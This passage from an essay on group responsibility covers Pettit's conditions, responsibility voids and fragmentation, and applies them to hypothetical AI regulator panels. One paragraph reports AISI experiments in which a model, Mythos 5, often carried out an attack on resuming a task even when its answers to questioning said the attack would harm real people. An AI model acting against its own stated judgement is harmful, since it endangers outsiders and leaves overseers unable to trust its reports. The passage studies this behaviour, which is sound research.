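Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that a group can be responsible in its own right if it meets three conditions:

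- It faces a choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong.
- It can understand the options and judge their value.
- It has enough control to act on those judgements.

A panel that rules on written premises, checks them for consistency and can reopen them has a fairly strong claim to meet these conditions. A panel that only counts votes on the outcome has a weaker claim, because it forms no judgement about the reasons. Pettit also makes the practical argument that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that a group did the harm and no one had to answer for it.

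The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing 193 people. The prosecution of the ferry company for manslaughter collapsed because the law required proof that an individual senior enough to represent the company was guilty. The UK has since passed a law that lets a court convict an organisation for how its activities were managed, without finding any one manager guilty.

The philosopher David Copp argues that a group can have a duty, or deserve blame, even if no member does. A member may have an excuse that the group lacks. Suppose that each regulator on a panel holds one part of the evidence that would clear a developer, and national secrecy laws forbid them to share it. Each regulator votes reasonably on what it knows, but the panel could have asked the regulators' governments for permission to pool the evidence and never did. On Copp's view, the panel could be to blame even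 though each regulator has a good excuse.

Critics such as the philosopher Seumas Miller reply that the responsibility belongs to the members jointly. In this example, they could have proposed the request together, and whoever wrote the panel's rules could have provided for such a request. This reply is convincing if someone had the power to change the rules and reason to see the problem, but less so if the rules are old and their writers have left.

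Another objection is that any penalty on a group ultimately falls on people. A fine on a public regulator falls on taxpayers, who had no part in the verdict. A panel of regulators should therefore take responsibility mainly by explaining the mistake, correcting the decision and compensating the developer.

#### AI systems as responsible agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares groups with AI systems. Both can pursue goals and affect the world without being human, so both raise the question of whether people are always responsible for what such systems and groups do. List tentatively argues that an AI system, like a company, could in principle be a responsible agent. But List thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have built them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone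 else.

The AISI experiments give a reason to doubt that current models meet Pettit's third condition. The researchers either questioned Mythos 5 about the attack or let it resume the task, starting from the same edited summary. When it resumed the task, it often attacked, even with summaries that led it to say, when questioned, that the attack would harm real people. Its answers to questions are therefore a poor guide to how it acts, which makes a liability transfer the more practical option for now. Before a test, the developer and the tester could agree in writing which of them would compensate outsiders. A panel could still investigate who was at fault, but the injured person would not have to wait for its verdict.

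### When no member is responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, are more sceptical than Pettit that a committee's decision can leave every member without responsibility. They call such a case a *responsibility void*. On their account, a person is responsible for a result if three conditions hold:

- *Agency*: the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- *Causal relevance*: the person's action was a necessary part of some set of actions that was sufficient for the result.
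- *Avoidance*: the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause of the result.

The second condition deals with the excuse that one vote made no difference. If all five regulators vote that a developer had a duty, no single regulator could change the result by voting differently. But any three votes are enough for the finding, and each vote is a necessary part of some group of three, so all five regulators help cause the finding.

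The third condition compares probabilities. Let ρᵢ(A, s) be the probability, given what member i believes about how the others will act, that i will not be a cause of result A after choosing s. If i in fact chose sᵢ and helped cause A, then i is responsible for A exactly when some other available choice s′ was safer in this sense:

ρᵢ(A, s′) > ρᵢ(A, sᵢ).

One of the three regulators rejected duty but accepted breach and causation. Its vote helped breach pass by two to one, so it helped cause the finding of liability. It could have made sure not to contribute by voting "no" on all three elements. The same is true of the other two regulators, so on this account all three are responsible for a verdict that none of them believed in.

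Pettit finds a void here because he doesn't regard a dishonest vote as a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees do, and they call the gap that honesty creates a *normative void*. An AI panel has good reason to discourage false votes, but if it forbids the regulators to misreport their views, it also takes away their only means of avoiding the verdict.

A panel could provide an honest alternative, such as giving each member the right to demand one more discussion and a second vote on the elements if most members disagree with the verdict that follows from their findings. Members who disagreed but didn't use this right would share responsibility for letting the verdict stand. The right would not guarantee a different verdict, but the account requires only a choice that makes a contribution less likely.

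#### Justified mistakes and failures to coordinate

Voids can also arise from mistaken beliefs. In an *epistemic void*, each member justifiably but falsely believes that they could not contribute to the harm, so no alternative looks safer. Braham and van Hees think the conditions for this are too peculiar to be much of a concern in committees. Even regulators who all relied on one misleading safety test would rarely be in an epistemic void, because they could rarely justify being *certain* that the test was right. If they should have allowed for even a small chance of error, a more cautious choice was available.

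Responsibility voids, in which no one is responsible for a harm, are harder to dismiss outside committees. In Braham and van Hees' example, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and must each choose between two equally likely venues. They choose different ones, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option with a better chance of success. By contrast, when a developer and a tester each assume that the other is monitoring an agent, either could have reduced the risk by monitoring it. There is a void only if neither had a reasonable way to do so.

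#### Divided responsibility as the price

A procedure that avoids voids may *fragment* responsibility, so that the people responsible for a result are responsible for different features of it. Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome they choose. The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, so it covers a panel choosing between withholding a model, allowing limited access and allowing full release, but not a panel choosing between "liable" and "not liable".

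One of their abstract examples fits such a panel. A single vote to withhold the model is enough to withhold it. If nobody votes to withhold it, a single vote for limited access is enough to limit access, so full release requires everyone's vote. Suppose each of three members is certain that the other two will vote for full release. If all three do, they are equally responsible for every feature of the result. If one votes to withhold the model instead, that member is responsible for every feature of the result, while the other two are responsible only for the panel not choosing limited access.

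The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices and beliefs will produce a void or fragmentation, so the problem may be rare in practice. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to a void, because a void leaves nobody with a reason to prevent the harm from happening again. They accept that fragmentation makes blame less transparent and can be unfair to members who had equal influence.

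People can also be partly responsible for an outcome that goes against their values. Braham and van Hees argue that people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire in the 2000 US presidential election were partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore. Similarly, a panel member who holds out for a complete ban with no chance of passing may share responsibility for a full release if their vote for limited access would have prevented it.

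Outsiders can assign responsibility in this way only if they know how each member voted and what alternatives each had. If a panel publishes only its joint verdict, outsiders can hold only the panel as a whole to account.
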